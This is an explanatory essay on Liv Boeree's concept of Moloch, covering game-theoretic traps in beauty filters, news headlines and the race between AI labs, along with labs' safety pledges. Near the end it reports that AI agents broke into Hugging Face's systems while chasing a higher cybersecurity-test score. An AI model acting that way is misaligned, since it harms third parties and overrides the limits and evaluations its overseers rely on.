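# Liv Boeree on Moloch and the AI race

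## Who Liv Boeree is and what she means by Moloch

Liv Boeree (born 1984) is a British science communicator and former professional poker player. She argues that many of the world's largest problems have the same cause, which is competition whose incentives push all players to act in ways that leave them all worse off. She calls this Moloch, after the god to whom people sacrificed their children in an old biblical story. Her main examples are beauty filters, news headlines and the race between AI companies. Boeree took a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester and learned poker in 2005 as one of five beginners on a television show. She won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo in 2010, worth €1.25 million, and a World Series of Poker team event in 2017. In 2014 she and fellow players founded Raising for Effective Giving, which asks poker players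 to donate part of their income to charities chosen for cost-effectiveness. It had raised more than $14 million by July 2020. She left professional poker in 2019, but returned for a tournament in the Bahamas in December 2024 and came fourth, winning $2.8 million. She has made films about Moloch since about 2021 and a podcast called Win-Win since 2023.

Poker is close to a pure zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the others lose. Boeree told the podcaster Tim Ferriss, in *Liv Boeree, Poker and Life*, that it rewards ruthlessness, and that anyone uncomfortable with bluffing should play something else. By the time she stopped playing, programs called solvers had changed the game. They compute a style of play that no opponent can exploit, and professionals spend their days memorising it. Two people who both played it perfectly would break even in the long run, so she was studying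 more and more for a share of shrinking winnings. Professionals had to do this work to keep up, but once they had all done it none had gained on the rest, which is a small example of the pattern she now calls Moloch.

The solver's style is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. This makes it safe for a poker player. Two players in a zero-sum game can never both do better by changing strategies, because every chip one of them gains comes from the other. Most of life is not zero-sum, so an equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. Boeree gave Ferriss the example of science, where researchers get prestige for announcing new findings but almost none for checking them. They chase novelty, and many of the results then fail to replicate. She got the idea of a bad equilibrium partly from *Inadequate Equilibria*, an online book by the AI theorist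 Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### From child sacrifice to game theory

Boeree tells the story of a war-obsessed cult that sacrificed what it loved most, its own children, to a demon-god called Moloch in return for military power. She told it in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg. Scholars disagree over whether the Hebrew word names a god or a type of sacrifice, and the verses in Leviticus that forbid the practice give no military motive for it. Boeree herself said in *Liv Boeree*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, that nobody knows whether the cult existed. Her point depends little on the history, because she uses the legend to describe a bargain in which people sacrifice something they value to win at something narrower.

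She traces the name through the film *Metropolis* (1927), whose hero has a vision of the machine beneath the city as Moloch, consuming its workers, and then through Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" (1956), which many readers take to be about capitalism. The blogger Scott Alexander brought the name into game theory in his July 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she credited Alexander with being the first to make Moloch the god of "multipolar traps", situations in which many competitors each gain by doing something that hurts them all. She told Fridman that the essay might be her favourite piece of writing.

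The larger claim, that Moloch is behind most threats to civilisation, owes more to Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of the Consilience Project, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risk. Boeree took from him the phrase "generator function" of existential risk, meaning one process that keeps producing new dangers to humanity's survival. She explained Moloch in those terms on the Lex Fridman Podcast about a year after her first film on the subject. Her long conversation with Schmachtenberger, Win-Win Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Moloch & Capitalism* (2023), appeared later, on 30 March 2023, and became the podcast's first episode.

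### Two factories on a river

On Clearer Thinking, Boeree defined Moloch as a problem of misaligned incentives, in which a competition rewards short-term goals and the whole system ends up worse off when everyone pursues them. In a multipolar trap, which she calls a Moloch trap, each player gains by making a harmful move whatever the others do, so they all make it and all lose. Her favourite example is a stadium where someone at the front stands up for a better view. The people behind then have to stand too, and soon the entire crowd has tired legs and the same view as before, even though nobody made a mistake.

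The simplest trap of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which the selfish move always gives each player a better result, yet both do better if neither makes it. Greenberg suggested a polluted river as an illustration, and Boeree agreed. Suppose two factories share the river and each must decide whether to filter its waste. The payoffs below are invented, and factory A's comes first in each pair.

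| | B filters | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A filters** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A pollutes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B filters, A gets 3 by filtering and 4 by polluting. If B pollutes, A gets 1 by filtering and 2 by polluting. A gets one more unit by polluting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both pollute and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had filtered. Neither can fix this alone, because a factory that starts to filter while the other pollutes drops from 2 to 1.

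These figures follow if a factory earns 6 on a clean river, a filter costs 3, and each untreated outflow does 2 units of damage to every factory on the river. A factory that skips the filter saves 3 and loses 2 to its own waste, so it comes out 1 ahead. Its neighbour also loses 2. That loss is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who chose the act, and it does not appear in the polluter's accounts.

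Boeree thinks Moloch is usually a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Adding players makes the outcome much worse. If ten factories share the same river and each outflow is as damaging as before, any one of them still gains 1 by polluting. Each earns 3 if all ten filter, but if all ten pollute, each bears 20 units of damage and ends at minus 14. Promising to filter doesn't remove the temptation to pollute either. In the version Boeree told on Hear This Idea, fish farmers around a lake all install filters and prosper, until one quietly switches the filter off to save money and the rest follow.

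In 2007 Boeree played a very similar game on the British quiz show *Golden Balls*, which ended with two finalists secretly choosing to split or steal a pot. If both split, they shared it. If one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Boeree chose to steal. The game doesn't match the factory example exactly, because a contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing whichever ball she picks, but stealing could never leave her with less money than splitting.

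### What makes a competition healthy

Boeree calls competition neutral in itself. She says it is by and large healthy when the individual player's reward is aligned with the good of the whole, and that the outcomes will be bad when it isn't. She counts the Olympics as healthy despite the fixed number of medals, because billions of people enjoy watching. She says the same of the rival teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, that raced to find the Higgs boson and then checked one another's results. A contest to build the most addictive social media platform is unhealthy by this standard.

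For the same reason, she doubts that any real game is zero-sum. Two people who play chess may learn something or become friends, and she is willing to call that a positive-sum game. She knows that game theorists use the term only for the payoffs inside the game, and she told Hear This Idea that she prefers "healthy" and "unhealthy" partly because those words don't provoke them. But while the sum of a game's payoffs can be checked, judging whether a game is "good for the whole" requires someone to decide who belongs to the whole and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Boeree admits that this takes moral philosophy and falls back on intuition, which she thinks most people share. She is probably right about addictive apps, but intuition gives little help where a test is most needed, when informed people disagree about whether a contest does more good than harm.

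On Clearer Thinking, Boeree named several conditions that turn a decent competition bad: poor information about what rivals are doing, large rewards combined with low penalties, the lack of a governing body, and a large number of competitors, which makes coordination harder. The river example shows how penalties and information interact. Polluting is worth 1, so a fine slightly above 1 stops it if the inspector catches every offender. If the inspector catches only one in ten, the fine has to exceed 10.

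Her own example is doping. An athlete who thinks each of 30 rivals has only a 5% chance of cheating will conclude that at least one of them is very likely to be cheating. Boeree doesn't give the arithmetic, but the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so the chance of at least one cheat is about 79%. With 100 rivals, that chance would be above 99%. The rivals are no less honest in a larger field, and the athlete should still expect 28 or 29 of the 30 to be clean, but believing the race is already unfair makes it easier to justify cheating too.

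The figure assumes that athletes decide independently, but Boeree's main example, the Russian doping scandal, suggests that they often don't. If all 30 rivals belonged to a single programme that doped either everyone or no one, the chance of meeting a cheat would fall to 5%, but in those cases all 30 would be cheating.

The athletes may be in a different game from the factories. The factory in the table pollutes whatever it believes about its neighbour, but an athlete might gladly run clean against clean rivals and dope only out of fear that they are doping. Game theorists call that an assurance game, in which restraint is each player's best move if the others are likely enough to show it too. Greenberg proposed that teams could solve the problem by proving to each other that they will not dope. That would be enough for the fearful athlete but not for the factory, which earns 4 instead of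 3 by polluting beside a neighbour that has proved it will filter. The factories need promises that bind each of them only so long as the other keeps its side.

### An explanation or a label

When asked whether Moloch is a source of many of the world's biggest problems, Boeree told Greenberg that "arguably, it's the source". She saw the same process in climate change, the clearing of the Amazon, the race to build advanced AI and the spread of clickbait. She had been more careful with Fridman a year earlier, saying that Moloch generates some existential risks but not others. An asteroid impact, for example, isn't caused by competition.

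The term "Moloch" is applied to so many things that it may not explain any of them. Boeree also told Fridman that Moloch is always negative "by definition", so calling a bad situation Molochian is not in itself a finding about it. A finding requires someone to identify the players, what each gains by the harmful move, and whether they would all prefer mutual restraint. An arms race fits well because both governments would rather spend the money on their citizens, but neither dares to stop first.

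The cattle farmer at the edge of the rainforest is a harder case. Boeree says the farmer clears the land because a neighbour would clear it anyway. If that is true, the farmer's restraint saves no trees, whereas a factory that filters its waste does make the river cleaner. The farmers as a group may well gain from the clearing, while people elsewhere bear the damage. That would be a serious externality but not a trap for the farmers, and they would have no reason to sign a pact to end it. Clickbait is a similarly mixed case, since much of the harm falls on readers rather than on the publishers who compete for them.

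The table can also make a situation look like a Moloch trap when it isn't one. Two shops in a price war face the same incentives as the two factories, but their customers are happy with the lower prices. Greenberg noticed the same problem in the original story, where the public may want both prisoners to go to jail. So a prisoner's dilemma isn't enough to make a Moloch trap in Boeree's sense. We still need her alignment test, even though it is vague about what counts as the whole.

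The two problems also need different solutions. Factories on a river need an inspector for as long as they operate, because the temptation to defect never goes away. Players in an assurance game may need only one well-organised effort to get them cooperating, after which they have reason to continue. Boeree calls both problems Moloch. She described to Ferriss people who are stuck doing one thing when they would all be happier doing another, and who would be just as stuck in that once they switched. This description fits the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma.

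The concept does add a prediction about people. If a Moloch trap is at work, replacing greedy people with decent ones will change little, because the replacements will face the same payoffs. That prediction could turn out false in a given case, so the concept is more than a label, and it gives reformers a reason to look at the rules before the personnel. It doesn't justify calling Moloch "the source". Boeree's account works best as a diagnosis that someone then has to check for each problem.

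When Greenberg brought up a serial killer who enjoys hurting people, Boeree agreed that Moloch doesn't cover him, because the term concerns people who play more or less within the rules of a badly designed game. She prefers to keep it to contests among many players, though she mentions the view that such a contest can end in dictatorship. She has also widened the term to include the mindset of the few who are selfish enough to make the harmful move first. And she allows that traps differ in strength. A government facing a nuclear rival has almost no choice, while someone on Instagram can refuse to use beauty filters. These additions are sensible, but they weaken the prediction, because if the character of the first movers matters, replacing them might help.

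Boeree uses a demon's name for a set of incentives, and in the description of the Schmachtenberger video she called Moloch "the bad guy of humanity's story" and warned that time to defeat it was running out. A listener could conclude from this that somebody is behind it all, or equally that nobody is to blame, which would suit an executive who did have a choice. Her host on Hear This Idea called Moloch an "anti-villain", with terrible effects and no head to cut off, and she accepted the description. She does not claim that the monster is real or has any agency. She defends the name by arguing that people remember things through stories and that an enemy they can picture, like a video game's "end boss", is easier to rally against than an abstract coordination problem.

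That is a claim about psychology, and she supports it mostly from experience. She told Clearer Thinking that strangers often write to her with ideas for solving Moloch, and that although many of the ideas aren't viable, she is encouraged by how many people are thinking about it. The letters suggest that the name holds people's attention, but also that some of her audience is looking for a single solution, when a fishing lake, a sprint final and a nuclear stand-off would each need a different one.

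## Beauty filters and news headlines as everyday examples

Boeree usually introduces Moloch with two examples that people know from their own phones, beauty filters and news headlines. Her first film on the subject, which Rebel Wisdom lists as "Moloch: The Beauty Wars", came out in the second half of 2021 and is about Instagram's beauty filters. In August 2022 she was still working on a sequel about news and social media, then called "The Attention Wars" and later released as "The Media Wars". In her 2023 TED talk, she discusses both examples before AI. She told the Lex Fridman Podcast that filters were a niche subject and that she had wanted to start small.

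### How filters become hard to refuse

A beauty filter alters a face in a photo or video, for instance by smoothing the skin or enlarging the eyes. Boeree told Ferriss that subtle filters are the most insidious, because even someone who knows the person may think the filtered image is just a good picture.

Boeree was trying to build a following on Instagram when she noticed that her filtered photos got more likes than her unfiltered ones. Other women in the same niche had the same reason to use filters. Once most of them did, filters gave nobody an edge, but each woman still had to see her own face beside the improved version. Boeree said on Hear This Idea that she would take a photo she loved, apply a filter, and then no longer like the original. Other influencers told her that filters made them feel terrible too, and they agreed that everyone should stop, but there were too many of them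 to organise it. She added that suspecting rivals of using filters can be enough to keep people using them, as with doping.

As an invented example, suppose a filter gains a woman 3 units of attention when her rivals don't use one, but lowers her self-esteem by 1 unit. The first woman to use it comes out 2 ahead. When everyone uses it, the advantages cancel and each woman is 1 below where she started. Anyone who then stops alone falls to minus 3, so they all keep using it.

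Boeree's own experience doesn't fit that last step. She told Clearer Thinking that she eventually won followers by making a point of refusing filters. In the invented example, refusing beats filtering if it attracts more than 2 units of extra attention. That extra attention probably shrinks as more people refuse, because unfiltered faces stand out only while they are rare. A poker champion can also get noticed for refusing in a way that a beginner can't. Most people will therefore likely use filters, while a few build a following by not using them. That fits her view that filters are a looser trap than an arms race.

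Good evidence supports the claim that filters win approval. In *What Is Beautiful Is Still Good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) had 2,748 people rate photos of 462 faces with and without a beauty filter. The filtered versions scored higher for attractiveness, intelligence and trustworthiness. Attractiveness had less influence on the other ratings among the filtered faces, which fits Boeree's point that the advantage fades once everybody uses a filter. But the participants were rating strangers, and higher ratings may not lead to more followers.

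### What filters do to self-image

Boeree makes a stronger claim in the TED talk, that filters are a cause of body dysmorphia among young people, according to the summary in Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. Body dysmorphic disorder is a psychiatric condition in which a preoccupation with flaws in appearance that others can barely see causes distress or disrupts a person's life. The experiments on edited photos measure something milder.

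In *Picture Perfect* (2018), Kleemans, Daalmans and colleagues showed 144 girls aged 14 to 18 either ordinary Instagram selfies or versions with retouched faces and reshaped bodies. The girls who saw the edited versions reported a lower body image immediately afterwards, especially if they tended to compare themselves with others. They also rated the edited photos more favourably and mostly didn't notice the reshaping. This is close to the trap Boeree describes, because the photos the girls liked more were also the harmful ones.

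Boeree's own case was different because the face she edited was hers. Mills, Musto and colleagues (2018), in *"Selfie" Harm*, randomly assigned 110 female students to post an untouched selfie, post one they could retake and retouch, or post no selfie. Both groups that posted felt more anxious and less attractive afterwards than the group that didn't. Retouching therefore didn't protect the women who did it, but since those who posted unedited selfies also felt worse, some of what Boeree blames on filters may come from putting one's face up for judgement.

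A meta-analysis by McComb, Vanman and Tobin (2023) gives an idea of the size of such effects. It pooled the results of experiments in which people saw social media posts by someone who seemed better off or better looking. On average, seeing the posts lowered body image by 0.31 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 62% of people who hadn't seen the posts would feel better about their bodies than the average person who had. The effect is modest, and the estimate covers all kinds of flattering posts, edited or not.

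Most of these experiments measured people's feelings within minutes, so they can't show whether years of using filters does more harm or whether people get used to them. They also didn't test for a psychiatric disorder. Some surveys link heavy editing to unhappiness, but this may be partly because people who already dislike their looks have more reason to edit. The evidence supports Boeree's account of how filters made her feel, but it doesn't yet show that they cause body dysmorphia, if she means the clinical condition.

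### Whether the platforms could end it

Influencers can't easily agree to give up filters, but a platform can quickly remove them for everybody. Boeree tends to describe the platforms' owners as trapped too. She told Fridman that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Instagram's parent company Meta, is "at the mercy of this, like everyone else".

A lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts gives a different picture. The complaint, parts of which became public in November 2023, alleges that several senior executives wanted to disable filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and that Zuckerberg vetoed the plan. He reportedly replied that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. Meta did face the kind of competitive pressure Boeree has in mind, since Snapchat and TikTok also offered filters. But if the allegation is right, Zuckerberg could have chosen to disable the filters,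 and his own colleagues were urging him to do so.

TikTok then announced in November 2024 that it would stop users under 18 from applying effects that enlarge the eyes, plump the lips or smooth the skin, while still allowing joke effects such as animal ears. In January 2025 Meta closed Spark, the system outside developers had used to make effects for Instagram and Facebook, and removed their filters. Meta attributed the closure to a change in its investment priorities and kept the effects it makes itself.

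Neither change does much for the women in Boeree's example. TikTok's limit doesn't apply to adults, and it works only if the company knows a user's age. Meta did remove many free, one-tap filters for everyone at once, which the influencers couldn't have arranged themselves. But they can still produce the same picture with other tools, such as Facetune, before uploading it, so the incentive to produce it remains.

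### Why headlines get angrier

Boeree thinks more competition between news outlets gave readers clickbait and polarisation, when it should have given them better journalism. She argued on Clearer Thinking that a few big broadcasters used to share the audience, until the internet allowed anyone to publish. With so many more people competing for the same attention, each does better with a more inflammatory headline, and an editor who holds back loses readers to one who doesn't. When they all write such headlines, the public trusts the whole profession less.

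She told Fridman that anger spreads posts better than any other emotion because it makes people comment on them or share them, while frightened or disgusted people are more likely to turn away. She also said that journalists spend their time on Twitter, where the algorithm favours the most divisive posts, and pass on what they find there to millions of people who never use the site.

The best test of the incentive comes from Upworthy, a website that tried several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed these trials in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Their data covered about 105,000 versions of stories, with 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

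Readers clicked about 1.5% of the headlines they saw, so a 2.3% increase from one more negative word means roughly 35 extra clicks for every 100,000 views, on top of about 1,540. That matters little for any single headline, but an editor who runs thousands of trials and always keeps the winner will drift towards negative words without deciding to. Upworthy's writers hadn't drifted very far, as their headlines still contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

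The results for particular emotions don't match her account as well. Sad words raised clicks and fearful words lowered them, while anger had no clear effect. But these results measure clicks, and Boeree was talking mainly about sharing. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, examined almost 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in anger raised an article's odds of making the most-emailed list by 34%. Awe had nearly as large an effect, and anxiety also raised the odds, although Boeree expects fear to put people off. Positive articles were also more likely to make the list overall. These results support Fridman's objection to Boeree's remark that "virality is Moloch." He said that good things can go viral, and she conceded that they sometimes do.

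Headlines have become more negative. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used a language model to label the emotion in 23 million headlines from 47 popular American outlets, and found that the share expressing anger roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019. Boeree would predict this, but those years also included two wars and a financial crisis. We can't separate the effect of competition from that of events using the trend alone.

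History also gives an example of competition improving the news. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, studied American city newspapers between 1870 and 1920, when cheaper paper and better presses made the business larger and more competitive. The share of papers that were independent of a political party rose from 11% to 62%, and their language became less charged. A paper that wanted to sell to a whole city had reason not to offend either party's supporters. An online publisher can survive on a small, scattered group of like-minded readers, so the effect of competition seems to depend on what wins an audience. Boeree's general view, that competition is neutral until we know its incentives, fits this evidence better than her shorter story in which more competition made the news worse.

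She also blames the headlines for more than they can have caused. In Gallup's polls, 72% of Americans trusted the mass media in 1976 and 28% did in 2025, but trust had already fallen to 44% by 2004, the year Facebook began. Her explanation of polarisation has a similar problem, because Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation had grown most among the oldest Americans, who use the internet least. Boeree could reply that older people get Twitter's quarrels second-hand from television, as her account of how journalists use the site predicts. She would find it harder to explain later work by the same three economists, who compared twelve rich countries over four decades and found that hostility between parties had fallen in six of them, even though all twelve have the internet.

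### Paying for attention

Boeree sees the same mistake in measurement behind both cases. Social media companies earn money from advertisements, so they measure how long people stay and how often they come back, and she points out that neither figure shows whether users are glad they spent the time. She told Clearer Thinking that she enjoys scrolling through Instagram but regrets the two hours afterwards. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested that a platform could occasionally ask a small sample of users how they felt about the last few minutes. Boeree first thought that a company that did this would lose out to those that didn't, but then considered that enough people now worry about their own use that they might reward it.

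She had suggested to Fridman that companies make a bigger change and charge for subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same for one visit a month as for 500, so the company no longer gains by making the site addictive. Some news publishers have already made this change. The *New York Times* has earned more from its readers than from advertisers since 2012, so some publishers can escape the competition for clicks. Few newspapers have its reputation, though, and those that stay free still need clicks. Subscribers may also enjoy being told how bad the other side is, in which case a paper could keep them by making them angry.

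The pull of a filter or a negative word is fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to find out whether people are stuck, meaning that they would rather leave if the others left too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied this among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. The students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. If their fellow students would leave as well, they were willing to pay an average of $28 to leave TikTok and $10 to leave Instagram. Many of them were using something they would have preferred not to exist, which is the closest anyone has come to reporting direct evidence of Boeree's trap. But the students were judging whole platforms, so the experiment doesn't show how much of that $10 was about filters.

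## The AI race argument and what companies have done since

Boeree gave her TED talk in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The talk builds up to the competition between frontier labs, the companies that make the most capable AI models. According to the Video Highlight summary, the labs compete for computing power, funding and talented staff. A chief executive may trust their own team to build powerful AI safely but still fear that a less careful team will release its system first if they go slowly. So they speed up and cut back on whatever slows them down, such as safety testing. Most of the labs also have investors who want returns soon, regardless of the company's founding mission.

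She went through the executive's reasoning again in January 2024 on Ground Truths, the cardiologist Eric Topol's podcast. She added that she would welcome more competition if it were trivially easy to align powerful AI (make it do what people want), because everyone would get the benefits sooner. But she had seen no compelling argument that the industry was heading in a good direction, and speeding up in a bad direction would only make things worse.

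By November 2025, when she appeared in The Last Invention's episode *The Scouts*, Boeree was "extremely concerned" that the world was on a "lose-lose path". She said if the United States and China race under present conditions, they are competing to go off a cliff first, and nobody wins. In the same episode, the physicist Max Tegmark read out a principle that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. It came from a list that many AI researchers and executives had signed years earlier. He thought the race had since compromised nearly everything on the list.

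### Would a careful lab rather rush?

When the labs' own employees began calling for a slowdown in the summer of 2026, Axios described the race as a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two factories on the river, in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The factories pollute whatever their neighbours do, but the executive in Boeree's talk is closer to the athlete who dopes only because rivals might be doping. If reckless AI could ruin the winner as well, a lab may gain little by rushing alone, which would make the race an assurance game. The payoffs below are invented, with lab A's first in each pair.

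| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. So A's best move depends on what it expects of B. If p is the probability that B is careful, being careful is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to A, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is the better choice when p is above 50%.

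These figures follow if advanced AI is worth 8 units in total, which two careful labs share equally. A lab that rushes alone takes 6 and leaves its rival 2, and two labs that both rush get 4 each. But if either lab rushes, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, which halves their expected payoffs.

If the chance of disaster is only 20%, rushing alone is worth 4.8, which is more than the 4 a lab gets when both are careful. A lab then does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The switch between the two games happens at a risk of one in three. Which game the labs are in therefore depends on how dangerous their leaders think rushed AI is, and the leaders disagree about this. A single optimistic lab will rush whatever the others do, and because the others have to expect this, they may rush too.

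As with the athletes, more rivals make it harder to be confident. If one reckless lab is enough to cause the damage, a lab that is 80% sure that each of four independent rivals will be careful can be only about 41% sure that all four will be.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a fuller model. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down by the same amount. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. The teams also have a degree of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is no better than a disaster.

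When the teams know each other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. If the leader is 0.1 ahead and the enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 it chooses 0.2, and with an enmity of 0.1 it chooses 1, which is completely safe. In this model, a close race is dangerous mainly when the enmity between the teams is high.

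The model also produces a result that seems to contradict Boeree, who lists poor information about rivals among the things that turn a competition bad. The danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's skill, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. But Boeree is concerned with information about rivals' conduct. In the assurance game, a lab needs to know whether its rivals are being careful, and it can learn that without finding out how good their models are.

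### Talking a race into existence

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, objected to the word "race" in a 2023 essay for *Time*, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She compared the labs to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully, but one person thinks of sprinting because somebody else might sprint first. In a 2022 essay, *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, she pointed out that people have held back from other technologies that promised large rewards, including human cloning. She also complained that many people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously trying.

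Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, examined the international version of the race argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China's government was then racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, although Americans often cited such a race as a reason to go faster and regulate less. He warned that believing in the race could bring it about.

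The table shows how that could happen. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to be careful should be careful too, since being careful is worth 2.8 and rushing is worth 2.6. If enough people tell the lab that the race is unavoidable, its estimate might fall to 40%. Being careful is then worth 2.2 and rushing 2.4, so the lab should rush, even though the technology hasn't changed. In a prisoner's dilemma the same talk would do no harm, because the lab would have rushed anyway.

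Boeree's language has some of this risk, because an executive who hears that everybody is in a trap has a reason to expect the worst of the others. But she also says in the same talk that people have escaped such traps before. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts were about governments, and it would be hard to call the race between American companies a fiction. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of their employees, says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

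### Hating the game

In the talk, Boeree tells her audience that the enemy is Moloch, not the chief executives, and that they should change the game instead of hating the players. This argument could excuse people who chose to race. Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar complaint about the employees, who had asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), The AI Daily Brief summarized the criticism as the industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself, and thought it had merit.

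Payoffs like those in the table can explain why a lab keeps racing, but not why its founders entered the race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that a careful company could set an example for the others. That may be right, but he and his co-founders are responsible for that judgement, and every new lab gives the existing ones another rival to worry about.

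Boeree told Ground Truths that the mindset of the people building AI is one of two parts of the problem. In the talk she had quoted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, without naming him, as saying of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The remark reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning poker. She thinks the urge to crush an opponent is fine at a card table, where everyone has chosen to play and outsiders come to little harm, but alarming in someone building a technology this powerful. She added that she deeply respects some of the other chief executives, and that even perfectly enlightened leaders would face the dilemma.

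She also asks these leaders to give up some of their own success for the greater good. This only makes sense if they have a choice, in which case they bear some of the blame when they refuse. Her slogan is therefore more useful for identifying what needs fixing than for deciding who is at fault.

Boeree posted the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for feedback. A reader who works on AI alignment, game theory and cooperative AI approved of nearly all of it but raised a different objection, that the request to leaders was speculative. Leaders' willingness to stop racing might not help at all, because those who tried might lose their jobs. The reader guessed that what matters is how much leaders stand to lose by holding back, perhaps in combination with their willingness. On this view, reformers should make it possible for companies to compete on safety instead of saying that they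 should.

In the table, a careful lab gets 1 when its rival rushes. If customers, investors or the law raised that figure above 2, being careful would be in a lab's own interest whatever its rival did. This seems more promising than appealing to people's character, though somebody still has to want the change enough to push for it.

Eight days after the talk went online in November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days, while most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode showed that formal power over a lab may have little effect when employees and investors want the lab to carry on. It didn't test what happens to a cautious leader, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candour, not of recklessness.

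### The race to the top

Boeree hopes for a race to the top, in which labs would compete to have the best security criteria and to devote the most computing power to alignment research. She thought some labs had started. Topol recalled that her talk credited OpenAI, which had pledged 20% of its resources to alignment, as well as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but that she had called these steps just words so far. The summary on the Effective Altruism Forum highlights Anthropic's scaling policy, a set of safety conditions that the company promised to meet before building more powerful models.

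Her caution was justified. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and former employees told reporters that the team had never received its promised share.

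Anthropic's policy lasted longer. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense if competitors were going ahead regardless. The executive in Boeree's talk reasons the same way, and Boeree had hoped Anthropic would resist that reasoning.

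Anthropic has since said that it might stop if others did. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, which would require the leading labs to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. A lab can make such an offer without giving anything up. A lab in an assurance game would make it sincerely, but one in a prisoner's dilemma could also make it and then keep going in secret, so actions that require a lab to give something up are better evidence than the offer.

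In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reported. Anthropic also announced temporary changes of pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than improvised slowdowns.

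Amodei also describes Anthropic's aim as a race to the top. In September he committed the company to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had this access. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had reached agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

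This is the best support so far for Boeree's hope, because one lab made a demanding safety promise and its main rival did something similar within about two months. OpenAI may not have been responding to Anthropic, since the Hugging Face break-in had given it its own reasons to act. Inspectors can't stop a lab that decides to rush, but they could provide the kind of proof that would reassure the fearful athlete. If they report on a lab's precautions but not on how capable its models are, its rivals will find it easier to be careful and won't get the information that makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*.

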